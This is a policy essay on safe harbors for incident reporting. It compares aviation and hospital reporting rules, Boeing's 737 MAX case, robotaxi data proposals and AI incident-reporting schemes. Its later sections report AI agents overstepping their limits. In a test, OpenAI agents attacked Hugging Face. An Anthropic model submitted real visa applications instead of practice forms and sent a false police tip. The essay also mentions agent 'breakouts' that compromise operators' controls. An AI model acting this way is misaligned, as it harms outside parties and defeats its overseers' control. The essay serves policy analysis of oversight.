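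ASRS does not protect anyone who reports an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports, with the reporter's name, to authorities such as the FAA. Most protected reports concern events in which nobody was hurt and nobody has a reason to sue. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, mostly covers events in which someone was hurt or has a reason to sue.

The ban on using the reports binds only the FAA, so a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask the pilot under oath what happened, or demand any copy of the report the pilot kept. NASA could not help the lawyer, because it no longer knows who wrote the report.

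### What airlines collect

Many US airlines run their own reporting schemes called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP) under agreements with the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports a mistake to the airline, generally within a day or so. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA does not penalize the employee, and the airline typically agrees not to use the report to discipline them. The committee rejects reports involving crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

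The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) lets an airline identify and question the employee who filed a report, which the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not. ASAP also depends on employees trusting their managers. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on when managers could discipline someone who had filed a report.

Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline downloads data from its planes' recorders and looks for patterns, such as crews repeatedly approaching a certain runway too fast. This can reveal errors that nobody reported. The airline gives the FAA combined data without names and must correct the problems it finds. Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA cannot use the data to punish the airline or its staff. FOQA is the aviation program most similar to a robotaxi company's collection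 of driving logs.

Federal regulations (14 CFR Part 193) let the FAA refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for safety information that companies and employees submitted voluntarily. The FAA can still publish summaries without names, and it can disclose the information to correct a danger or assist a criminal investigation.

Part 193 restricts the FAA and does not mention the airline's own copy, so courts have had to decide whether crash victims can get ASAP reports in discovery. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida gave the airline's reports a limited privilege. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused Comair the same privilege in a case over a plane that had taken off from the wrong runway in Lexington and crashed, killing 49 people. An airline employee writing a report therefore cannot be sure that a victim's lawyer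 will never read it.

### The ban on using accident reports in court

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), neither side in a lawsuit for damages from a crash may use any part of the NTSB's final report on the crash. The NTSB and the courts interpret this to cover the Board's analysis and conclusions, but not the factual reports its investigators write during the investigation. A jury can therefore see measurements of the wreckage and hear an investigator describe them, but it cannot hear which party the Board blamed. The same rule applies to the Board's car investigations, including the one into Walter Huang's death in a Tesla.

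The ban keeps the NTSB from becoming an expert witness in every crash case, which would give companies a reason to fight its investigators over each sentence of its reports. It can hurt a manufacturer too, because a company that the Board has cleared can't show the jury that finding. But the manufacturer has another advantage, because its engineers can join the investigation to provide knowledge of the aircraft that the Board needs. The victims' lawyers must stay out, though they can read the published report and hire experts who may reach the same conclusion.

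| Rule | Who benefits | Protected from whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS confidentiality | People who report, and anyone they name | The FAA | Their identities, except in accidents and crimes |
| ASRS waiver | The person who reports | The FAA | Fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations |
| ASAP | Airline employees | The FAA and the employer | Penalties and discipline over accepted reports |
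| FOQA | The airline and its staff | The FAA | Penalties based on recorded flight data |
| Part 193 | Whoever volunteered the information | People who request it from the FAA | Release of the information |
| 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) | Whichever side the Board's report would hurt | The other side in a damages suit | The Board's analysis and conclusions, but not the facts |

Most of these rules protect individuals from the regulator. Companies get some protection too, and under a separate program an airline or aircraft maker that discloses its own violation to the FAA can usually avoid a fine. But none of the rules frees a manufacturer from paying the people its product injures. A robotaxi company that wants immunity from an injured cyclist's lawsuit is asking for protection that aviation's reporting rules do not give aircraft makers such as Boeing.

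Congress has also protected makers of small planes from lawsuits, but for a different reason. Lawsuits over decades-old aircraft were damaging the industry, so the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers once a plane is 18 years old. The law does not cover airliners in scheduled service. A manufacturer loses the protection if it knowingly misled the FAA about a safety matter connected to the accident, or withheld required information about it.

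### Denmark's experiment with confidentiality

Denmark offers an unusually good test of whether confidentiality affects incident reporting, because it removed that protection and later restored it. In 1997, the aviation authority had to release incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen. Parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to change the law and restore confidentiality.

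SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes a system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and breaching their confidentiality is an offense. Employers can still retrain controllers or take them off duty, but not as punishment.

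The immunity covers only the person who reports. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too. Each may expect the other to report, so staying silent is risky even for someone who doubts the promise of immunity.

Controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled in the first year of the new law, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) compares the 15 with all 980 reports filed that first year, which is misleading because the new law also covered many other kinds of event.

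Pilots' reports rose by more than 75% after the law took effect in August 2001, according to the Danish authority's own figures in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, and about 24% of them, some 870, concerned air traffic control. It gives no earlier count for controllers but says that many of these events had previously gone unreported.

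These increases do not show how much immunity achieved on its own, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. The earlier fall is better evidence about confidentiality. Outsiders gained access to the reports in 1997, while reporting was still voluntary, and Christensen mentions no change in the penalties that year. Publicity alone may have deterred pilots, though a published report could also have drawn a prosecutor's attention.

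Prosecution seems to have had a similar effect in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing another jet being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Moxon reports that, according to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, incident reports then fell by half.

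A promise not to prosecute people who report errors may not be enough if the law still allows prosecution. New Zealand's aviation authority told the Global Aviation Information Network that it tried to act only against reckless conduct, but that its statute also made carelessness an offense. The authority thought this was why many people there hesitated to report.

Dekker and Laursen found "a huge increase in willingness to report" wherever a reporting system had become confidential, though one of their two examples is Danish air traffic control. Overall, the evidence is fairly persuasive for pilots and controllers who feared losing their jobs or going to prison. It is much weaker for companies worried about damages, because the Danish law did not change what airlines owed injured passengers.

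### Why more reports do not prove more safety

An outsider who sees only the number of error reports cannot tell whether safety has improved. Suppose controllers make 100 serious mistakes a year and report 10 of them. A new law then leads them to report 40% of their mistakes, and better training cuts the mistakes to 60. They now file 24 reports, more than double the earlier count, even though safety has improved. If the training had failed and mistakes had risen to 120, the count would also have risen, to 48.

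NASA warns users of ASRS data that reporting is voluntary, that nobody has verified the reports, and that some groups know about the system or are willing to use it more than others. The number of reports on a problem therefore can't show how common the problem is, but it does give a minimum. If 800 pilots separately report 800 different altitude errors, there were probably at least 800 errors, but there could have been 8,000. A Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal thought that controllers probably left more than 10 incidents unreported for each one they reported.

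Skeyes, Belgium's air traffic control company, counts ten times as many reports per 100,000 flight movements as in 2010, but says this does not mean there were more events (*Safety culture*). Part of the increase came from a European regulation that widened the range of events staff had to report. Swiss officials attributed a recent rise in logged incidents partly to a better reporting culture and partly to the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic (Swissinfo, *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland*).

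A fall in reports is hard to interpret because it can mean fewer incidents or less reporting. Denmark's authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. It received 23 reports of private planes entering runways without permission that year, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may first have taught pilots to report the problem and then to avoid it. Pilots may instead have tired of reporting, but reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, so there is no sign of a general loss of interest.

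Reports are useful even when nobody can calculate rates from them. Danish analysts read the runway reports and found that most involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, so they knew where to act.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation's reporting system did not stop Boeing from misleading the FAA about the 737 MAX. The airliner had software called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at lower speeds. Two Boeing employees concealed this from the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and the group left MCAS out of its training report. 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 (Lion Air) and Ethiopia in March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines) killed 346 people. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

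Boeing had a commercial motive for its deception about MCAS, which fear of lawsuits does not explain. It wanted to sell a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Boeing could have avoided a fine by disclosing a violation to the FAA, but it might still have lost sales by telling the truth about MCAS.

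In March 2019 the Dallas Morning News found several complaints about the 737 MAX that pilots had filed with ASRS after the first crash, including one from a captain who called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." Most of the problems they described were probably not caused by MCAS. But the captain had identified the lack of information about the plane months before the second crash. The pilots' candid reports could not make up for what the manufacturer had hidden, and the planes kept flying.

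The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted the conduct and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Airlines therefore got about 70% of the money, and the penalty for deceiving the regulator was about 10%.

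In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken that agreement by not running an adequate program to prevent fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing promised another $444.5 million for the families and about $455 million for safety and compliance, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025).

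O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 but objected to the agreement because it let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious," since it had a signed confession (*United States of America v. The Boeing Company*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). But he held that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with the prosecutor. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. Two weeks later, they asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026), and no decision on that request had surfaced by early December.

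Payments from the second family fund were about to begin in September 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). The two funds total $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families could also sue, and most settled on secret terms. *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (CP24, 2026) reports that Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million to one family in May 2026 and $29 million to another in August.

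The trials revealed less about Boeing than *Benavides* did about Tesla. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families in the Chicago litigation gave up their claims for punitive damages. The juries therefore had to decide how much Boeing should pay, but not what its managers had known. The public learned much of that from Congress, prosecutors and journalists.

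### A stronger shield for hospitals

Medicine has gone further than aviation in preventing injured people from using an organization's error reports against it in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts and analyses of errors to outside bodies called patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. The material hospitals prepare for these organizations is privileged in federal and state courts, with narrow exceptions.

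Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug. The patient's lawyer can get the medical chart and question the nurse. But if the hospital analyzes the error for a patient safety organization and finds that two vials looked alike, the lawyer probably can't get the analysis. The robotaxi company in the San Francisco example would need to route its 12-page analysis through lawyers to get similar protection.

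Court disputes have mostly concerned documents that serve two purposes. Many states require hospitals to record or report serious errors, and hospitals have tried to shield those records by putting them into the federal system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court refused to protect an incident report that state rules required. Florida's highest court ruled similarly in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), partly because the state constitution grants a right to see records of medical errors. The federal health department said in 2016 that the privilege does not cover records made to meet an outside legal requirement.

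Other courts have interpreted the privilege more broadly. An Illinois appeals court held in 2012 that the pharmacy chain Walgreens could withhold reports of medication errors even from the state's regulator. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that a document can be privileged even if it does not exist solely for the patient safety organization. A hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the privilege covers an analysis no law requires, but less confident that it covers a basic report of what happened.

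Protection from lawsuits also can't prompt staff to report errors they don't recognize. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the federal health department's inspector general studied Medicare patients who had been harmed in hospital in 2008 and found that staff had reported only 14% of the events. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. The 2008 cases predate the rules that put the 2005 law into effect, so the study does not test the law, but it suggests that fear was not the main obstacle to reporting.

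### Michigan's offer of money along with the truth

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors without first asking for immunity. They investigated each complaint and told the patient what they had found. If the care had been unreasonable, they apologized and offered compensation. If they thought it had been reasonable, they explained why and defended themselves in court if necessary. Michigan law required patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which gave the hospitals time to investigate.

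*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims against the hospitals from 1995 to 2007. After the program was fully in place, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs fell by about 59%.

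The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the program may have caused only part of the improvement. The hospitals also employed their doctors and insured them through their own company, an unusual arrangement that let a single organization admit an error and pay for it. Mello and colleagues (2016) found that a similar program in Washington State struggled where separate hospitals, doctors and insurers had to agree. A robotaxi company that owns its cars and writes its own software looks more like the Michigan hospitals, although its outside insurer might object to an early admission.

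Later studies are encouraging but less dramatic. Kachalia and colleagues returned to the question in 2018, this time comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such a program with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in claims and legal defense costs were better at some of the four, other outcomes did not clearly change, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This is better evidence than the Michigan study, and it suggests that openness is affordable more than that it saves a lot of money.

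The health researcher Bruce Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that a similar program at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago roughly halved claims and nearly doubled the number of incident reports from staff. The increase in reports is the result most relevant to the incident record, because it occurred while patients kept their right to sue. The study covered only one hospital, which changed several practices at once, including how it investigated errors and supported the staff involved.

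Compensating patients may matter more than legally protecting doctors' apologies. Many states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* that these laws did not reduce malpractice claims overall, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology can alert a patient to an error without compensating them for it.

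Michigan's approach does little for the public record on its own, because the patient learns what went wrong but other hospitals may not. If the robotaxi company told the cyclist about the parked van and paid for the broken collarbone, the cyclist might never sue, and the engineer's analysis would never become a court exhibit.

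## Safe-harbor proposals for self-driving cars and AI agents

A safe harbor protects a company or person from specific legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting a failure promptly. Robotaxi companies and AI developers have few of the protections that pilots and hospitals do, and researchers, industry groups and the White House have all suggested new ones. Many proposals cite aviation as their model. But several offer only confidentiality, which keeps a report out of the news but still lets an injured person's lawyers demand it.

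### What the drafters have to decide

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, such as who reports and how close an event came to causing harm. Anyone drafting a safe harbor has to answer a narrower set of questions:

- Who gets the protection? An engineer who fears dismissal needs a different rule from a company that fears a verdict.
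- Which consequences does it remove? It could waive a fine, protect a permit, keep a report away from juries, or cancel the injured person's claim altogether.
- Which events qualify? A rule for near misses affects fewer lawsuits than a rule for injuries.
- Who holds the reports? Companies will probably tell more to a body like NASA, which can't punish them, than to the agency that issues their permits.
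- What does the public see? It could be every report, summaries without names, or nothing.
- What forfeits the protection? The usual candidates are lateness, lying, deliberate misconduct and failure to fix the fault.

The consequences that a safe harbor blocks also determine who has to create it. NHTSA could probably promise on its own not to fine a company over a near miss that the company reported voluntarily. It could not stop the California DMV from suspending the company's permit, or a state judge from letting a jury read the report. Preventing either would take an act of Congress, and federal vehicle law currently favors the injured person, since a manufacturer that meets every federal safety standard can still owe damages under state law.

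### Two designs for robotaxi data

Aleksandar Bauranov's essay in Issues in Science and Technology is mainly about failures that recur across companies. Eight months after the Cruise dragging, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier during a turn. Like the Cruise car, it then tried to pull over, pushing the snagged barrier and scraping five parked vehicles. Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

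Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives like the FAA's. When one company's car behaved dangerously, NHTSA would describe the behavior and require every operator to test its own cars for it, correct it and demonstrate the result by a deadline. NHTSA would not prescribe how to write the software. A directive about driving off after a collision could have made Waymo check its cars before one of them hit the barrier.

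This design avoids part of the conflict between safety and secrecy, because NHTSA needs to tell other companies only what the car did, and the engineers' explanation of why it did so can stay private. However, a directive would put every operator on notice of the danger, and a plaintiff could cite a missed deadline as evidence of negligence.

Bauranov would also extend NHTSA's crash-reporting order to events such as unplanned shutdowns of the automated system, takeovers by remote staff, sensor problems and emergency braking. Bauranov wants the proposed confidential channel for near misses to be "nonpunitive" but does not discuss damages suits. If "nonpunitive" means only that NHTSA won't impose a fine, a cyclist's lawyers could still ask for the report.

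Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name from a report to NASA hides the pilot's identity because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. Waymo accounts for more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, so almost any robotaxi report is probably about Waymo, even with the company's name removed. Bauranov counts the small number of operators as an advantage because a few companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds of airlines, but it is a disadvantage for any scheme that depends on hiding who reported.

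*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, proposes a different arrangement. A public dashboard would show miles driven and incidents per million miles, broken down by road type and driving conditions. Only regulators and approved researchers would see the most detailed data. Companies could report less severe events, such as hard braking and blocked intersections, as monthly or quarterly totals. If a company's totals rose above a set threshold, it might temporarily have to report in more detail and submit a plan to correct the problem.

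The dashboard would supply the mileage that NHTSA has declined to collect, so readers could compare companies more fairly. But the public might lose the crash narratives, since Fung and colleagues want to spare people from sifting through individual reports. Journalists could then no longer match a company's account to a local news story. A company near a threshold would also have a reason to define "hard braking" in its own favor. Bauranov's proposed common classification of incidents would make that harder.

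Restricting access in this way should reassure companies that worry about competitors, but it would do little to reduce their fear of litigation. A plaintiff could still demand the same data from the company in discovery, and Fung and colleagues propose no protection from lawsuits. They see this year's federal transportation bill as an opportunity to create the system, and suggest that a national standard could override burdensome state requirements. Depending on the standard's wording, researchers could lose some of the detail that California now collects.

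Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, and the law professor William Widen have argued that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would pay if the computer drove negligently. The cyclist in the San Francisco collision would then have to show only that a careful human would not have turned across the bike lane, and would not need to hire experts to find the defect in the software.

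This is the opposite of a safe harbor, but it could make some reports more candid. If the video is enough to win the case, an engineer's sentence about the lost bicycle adds little to the company's expected damages, so the company saves less by leaving it out. The sentence would still be dangerous in a claim for punitive damages, where the jury considers what the company knew. Cheaper cases would also reveal less about the technology, because the plaintiff's lawyers would have less reason to investigate it.

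### How AI agents made the question urgent

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test, not a product in customers' hands. It led to limited, voluntary investigations that identified some lessons for developers but left important questions unanswered, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

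OpenAI notified the European Union, but California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI notes. California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but defines the term narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

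Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which probably explains the officials' view. The threshold is like a crash-reporting rule that covers only collisions with injuries, but a break-in at another company reveals much more about an AI agent than a minor collision does about a car. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders might have learned little even if OpenAI had filed one. The European rules are broader, but GovAI points out that they do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

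California sued OpenAI in November over an incident that was too minor to require a report. The state sought civil penalties and an injunction, and cited some of the company's own disclosures. A lawyer would therefore see little legal benefit in voluntarily reporting a similar incident.

### Anthropic's visa forms and the White House's response

OpenAI published its voluntary reports after outsiders had exposed two of its incidents. OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed a series of breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies have been deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

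Anthropic disclosed several incidents on October 9, 2026. In one, a model it was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form but submitted applications through the State Department's real website. It sent one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic informed the department the day before publishing its report.

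According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticized the delay. Most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the company would have met a safe-harbor deadline of, say, 30 days from detection. If the 30 days ran from the event, the company would have lost its protection before it found the tip.

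The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling developers that they must report and remedy such incidents. Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force repeated the demand in mid-October, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Developers thus had a duty to report with no stated penalty for ignoring it or benefit for complying.

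Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for training and testing AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They defined a "control near-miss" as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

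The agencies also asked developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and write after-action reports. Hoefer observes that a candid report could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to show what a company knew and when. Many data-breach lawyers stopped commissioning such documents after the Capital One ruling. A developer that writes them because a federal agency recommends it for safety may find it harder to argue that it wrote them to get legal advice.

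### An industry exchange without legal protection

In August 2026, members of an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The contributors included Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations, look for recurring failures and publish practical advice.

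The Linux Foundation cites NASA's reporting system as an example, but that system depends on the FAA's promise not to punish pilots. SAFE's sponsors can't make a similar promise because they have no power to punish anyone. They say the exchange would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations and focus on learning more than blame, but their announcement mentions no protection from lawsuits or regulators. Companies could sign confidentiality agreements with one another, but those would not block a subpoena.

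Joining could even increase a company's legal risk. Sending an outside body an incident analysis that the company's lawyers had commissioned might waive legal privilege. A plaintiff could also subpoena the exchange, which would hold reports from many companies. NASA avoids that problem by removing the names. SAFE could do the same, but to warn the victims it would first need to know which company's agents had attacked whom.

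The exchange could still be useful for information that is awkward to publish but carries little legal risk. A developer might share a test that catches a certain failure without describing the incident that prompted it. SAFE's sponsors hope to publish such reusable tests and detection rules. Companies would probably be slower to submit a full account of a serious break-in while a lawsuit was likely.

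### Lighter treatment for companies that report cyberattacks

In November 2026 the White House task force recommended relief for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks. It urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It also wanted to protect operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, from punishment by regulators.

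A White House memo dated December 7 turned the recommendation into an instruction. It orders agencies to "immediately review their existing policies" and encourage "voluntary and proactive information sharing" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

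*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that only two months earlier, the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable when their agents attack others and the relief goes to the companies attacked. In the July incident, Hugging Face would qualify for relief and OpenAI would not. But the distinction will not always be so clear. If a hacker manipulated one bank's AI agent into breaking into another bank, the first bank would be both a victim and a source of the attack.

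The memo's "safe harbor" also has limited legal force. A president can tell federal agencies to use their enforcement powers sparingly, but the memo cannot prevent customers from suing over stolen data or California's attorney general from suing under state law. Congress provided some lasting protection for sharing threat data in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but the Reuters story in The Express Tribune says the law is due to expire in December 2026.

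### Compulsory reports, voluntary reports and a deposit

GovAI's brief, which covers AI developers directly, recommends that governments require them to report both incidents and near misses. The reports would include failures during training, testing and internal use, a scope that would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and show that they had fixed the fault. To encourage candor, GovAI suggests that governments pilot safe harbors for companies that report early.

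A small-scale test seems sensible, because the best evidence for safe harbors comes from individual pilots and air traffic controllers. Nobody has shown that they work on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. GovAI's other recommendations would also make a safe harbor less risky for the public. If the developer must preserve its logs and an outsider investigates, a misleading report is easier to detect and an injured person depends less on it.

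Many proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made an early case for this and added a channel for reports from the public. In the usual version, companies must report serious harm and may report near misses. GovAI would make near-miss reports compulsory too. That would produce a fuller record if regulators could detect omissions, but a near miss by definition leaves no victim to complain about a missing report. A voluntary channel with good legal protection might therefore collect more near-miss reports than an unenforceable requirement.

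The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes regulation that would protect developers from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework." In a voluntary version of the framework, developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A company that had deposited $20 million and recovered $5 million could lose the remaining $15 million if it hid an incident, without anyone having to prove in court that the omission had injured someone.

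The phrase "arising from participation" might protect a developer only from claims that the report itself caused, for example by revealing a customer's secrets, or it might also cover claims over the reported incident. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in, the narrower reading would help OpenAI little, but the broader one could let it escape the suit because it had reported the break-in.

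A federal shield would work against state claims only if Congress settled these questions. A shield that still let California use the reports would not have changed OpenAI's position much in November. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pending bill that combines incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state law in three areas.

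| Proposal | Events | Who sees the details | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauranov, in Issues in Science and Technology | Robotaxi near misses | A confidential reporting channel | No punishment, with damages suits left open |
| Fung and colleagues | Robotaxi crashes and minor events | Regulators and approved researchers | None |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | A neutral industry body | None announced |
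| White House memo | Cyber vulnerabilities and incidents | Government and other companies | Possible relief from federal regulators |
| GovAI | AI incidents and near misses, including in testing | Authorities and independent investigators | Trial safe harbors for early, candid reports |
| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Information that developers share under the framework | Depends on the framework | Liability arising from participation |

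### How a safe harbor can reward waiting

Critics of safe harbors worry that a company will hide a failure until somebody is about to expose it, and then report it to get the protection. This can happen even if the safe harbor waives only fines.

Suppose a developer's agent has damaged another company's systems, and disclosure would add $2 million to the damages the developer expects to pay. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the facts will come out anyway, and it would then pay the same $2 million plus a $10 million fine for concealment. Silence therefore costs an average of $3.6 million (30% of $12 million), so the developer does better to report at once.

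A safe harbor that waives the fine for any developer that confesses before the regulator makes contact can give the developer a reason to wait. If the developer would see exposure coming four times out of five, perhaps because a journalist calls first, it would pay the fine in only one exposure out of five. The expected cost of silence would then be 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million, which is less than the $2 million cost of reporting.

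A short deadline solves much of this problem, which is why aviation's schemes have one. If the waiver expired 10 days after the developer discovered the damage, a confession prompted by a journalist months later would not qualify. But a deadline that starts at discovery also gives the developer a reason not to look for damage, as the false police tip illustrates. Regulators could require a minimum level of monitoring, or deny protection to a company that ignored an alert from its own systems. They could also deny protection once an outsider had found the incident.

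The other common objection is that a safe harbor takes evidence away from the people a company has hurt. How serious this is depends on what the law protects.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Congress has written a narrow version of this rule for cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in important industries to report serious attacks to a federal agency. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the report, or drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it, or use them in court, but they can still demand everything else. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they got only from the report. A company that does not report until the agency subpoenas it risks losing some of this protection.

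A similar rule has existed for road safety since the 1980s. It protects information that state and local governments collect when they apply for federal money to improve dangerous roads. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. The Supreme Court held that the law protected information the county had gathered for its funding application, but not the original accident reports that the sheriff held for police work.

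Under such a rule, the robotaxi company in San Francisco could tell NHTSA plainly that its software had lost track of the cyclist, and NHTSA could publish that statement, but the jury would never hear it. The cyclist's lawyers could still get the log, the video and the engineer's chat messages, and could question the engineer under oath. They might find the case easier to investigate, because they would know from the published report what to ask for.

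The rule would not make the engineers more candid with one another, because it would not protect their chat messages. If the company wrote the 12-page root-cause analysis both to repair the software and to inform NHTSA, a test limited to documents written solely for the report would exclude it. A broader test would cover the analysis, but would also tempt companies to label every damaging analysis as part of a report, as some hospitals have tried to do.

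A safe harbor would hurt plaintiffs most when they need to prove what a company knew, as the victims in *Benavides* did with Tesla's earlier crash reports. Congress could make an exception for claims that a company knowingly ignored a danger, but companies fear this use of their reports most, so the exception might remove much of their incentive to write candidly. A compromise would let plaintiffs prove when a company reported a problem without showing the jury the company's analysis.

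### Protecting near misses only

Keeping near-miss reports out of court harms no one at first, because a near miss has no victim. But if the same fault later injures someone, the protected report may be the best evidence that the company knew about the fault.

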